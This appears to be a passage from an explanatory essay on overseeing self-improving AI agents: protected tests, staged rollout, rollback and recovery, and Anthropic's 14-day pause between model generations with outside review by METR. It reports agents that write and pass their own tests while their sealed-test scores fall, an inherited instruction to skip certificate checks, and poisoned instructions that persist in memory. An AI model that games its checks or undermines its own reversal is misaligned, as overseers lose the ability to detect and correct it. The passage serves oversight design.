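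Voyager's success is evidence that an agent can choose well what to practise. It is weaker evidence that an agent can judge whether practice has worked, because Minecraft itself shows whether the agent has made a tool. Without such a signal, a system would have to evaluate its learning with the same judgement that the learning may have changed. Liu and van der Schaar want people and agents to share these decisions, and they warn that oversight will have to develop along with the agents.

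### Protected tests and gradual adoption

A held-out test uses tasks that played no part in designing a change. Pu and colleagues recommend using separate evidence to design changes, to decide whether to adopt them, and to measure real progress, and never showing the system the progress results. Without this separate measure of progress, a system can appear to improve while getting worse. In a study by Guo and colleagues, agents that wrote their own tests kept passing them while their performance on sealed tests fell. Using outside tests to decide which changes to adopt reduced the decline.

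Protected tests address a system's bias towards its own work, but they measure only what their designers included. Some acceptance rules require a new version to keep the skills of the old one, for instance by solving every problem the old version solved, but the new version can still lose a skill that nobody thought to test.

Staged adoption limits the harm from faults that the tests miss. Developers give the new version a small share of the work, watch the results, and gradually extend its use. Suppose a change causes a serious fault in one task out of 1,000. The fault has only a 10% chance of appearing in the first 100 tasks, but a 95% chance of appearing within 3,000. Pu and colleagues describe MedRSI, a medical system that looks for new tools quickly but registers them for use much more cautiously, after checking them across groups of patients.

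Staged adoption works poorly for faults that appear only at full scale or that look like success. A successor might give slightly biased research advice from its first day without anyone objecting.

### Undoing a change

A system that keeps its old versions can return to one after a bad change, but only if someone notices the fault. For example, later Hyperagents inherited an instruction to skip certificate checks, which did not hurt their performance on harmless tasks. Pu and colleagues report that the instruction disappeared in the run that Roesner and Kohno tested after they switched to a benchmark that penalised the weakness, but by then they knew what to look for.

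A fault is harder to undo when it is discovered late. If it enters with the tenth change and someone notices it after the sixtieth, restoring the last clean version also discards the 50 later changes. Developers can try to remove only the faulty change, but some of the later ones may depend on it.

Restoring the program may not remove the fault either, because the agent may have stored the fault's effects in memories, saved skills or copies passed to other agents. Pu and colleagues cite research in which hidden malicious instructions continued to affect agents after the researchers had removed the instructions' original source. Restoring the program also can't recall an email or reverse a payment. Pu and colleagues distinguish rollback, which restores an earlier version, from recovery, which also deals with everything the faulty version left behind. They recommend keeping the power to approve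 changes and restore old versions outside the part of the system that can modify itself, because a bad change could otherwise disable its own reversal.

### Waiting between generations

A pause gives people time to find faults in a new system before it helps build the next one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen its own.

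The trial is too recent to have shown any effect, but a 14-day wait probably slows research very little at present. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one. Researchers can keep using the old model during the wait, so they lose only about three days of progress. The wait would matter more if new generations came very quickly. If each model had to wait 14 days before helping to build the next, there could be at most 26 generations in a year. A 90-day wait would limit that to four.

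Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is a concrete benefit, but the count doesn't measure how serious the issues were or how many the staff would have found without the delay. Security faults are also easier to recognise than a model's mistaken beliefs about itself.

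Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and only it decides when its safety work is finished. The author still believes that Anthropic moved the date, since the company also reported a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A further weakness of the 14-day rule is that it exempts work on safety, security and alignment, and Anthropic decides which research counts.

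Outside assessment could supply some of the missing evidence. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. A company might prefer to estimate this itself, but there is no evidence yet that the assessment has changed a decision about a model.

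Assessors also need enough time. METR's review of the February risk report took three months, and a review that long would not fit into a 14-day wait unless the assessors began it before the model was finished.
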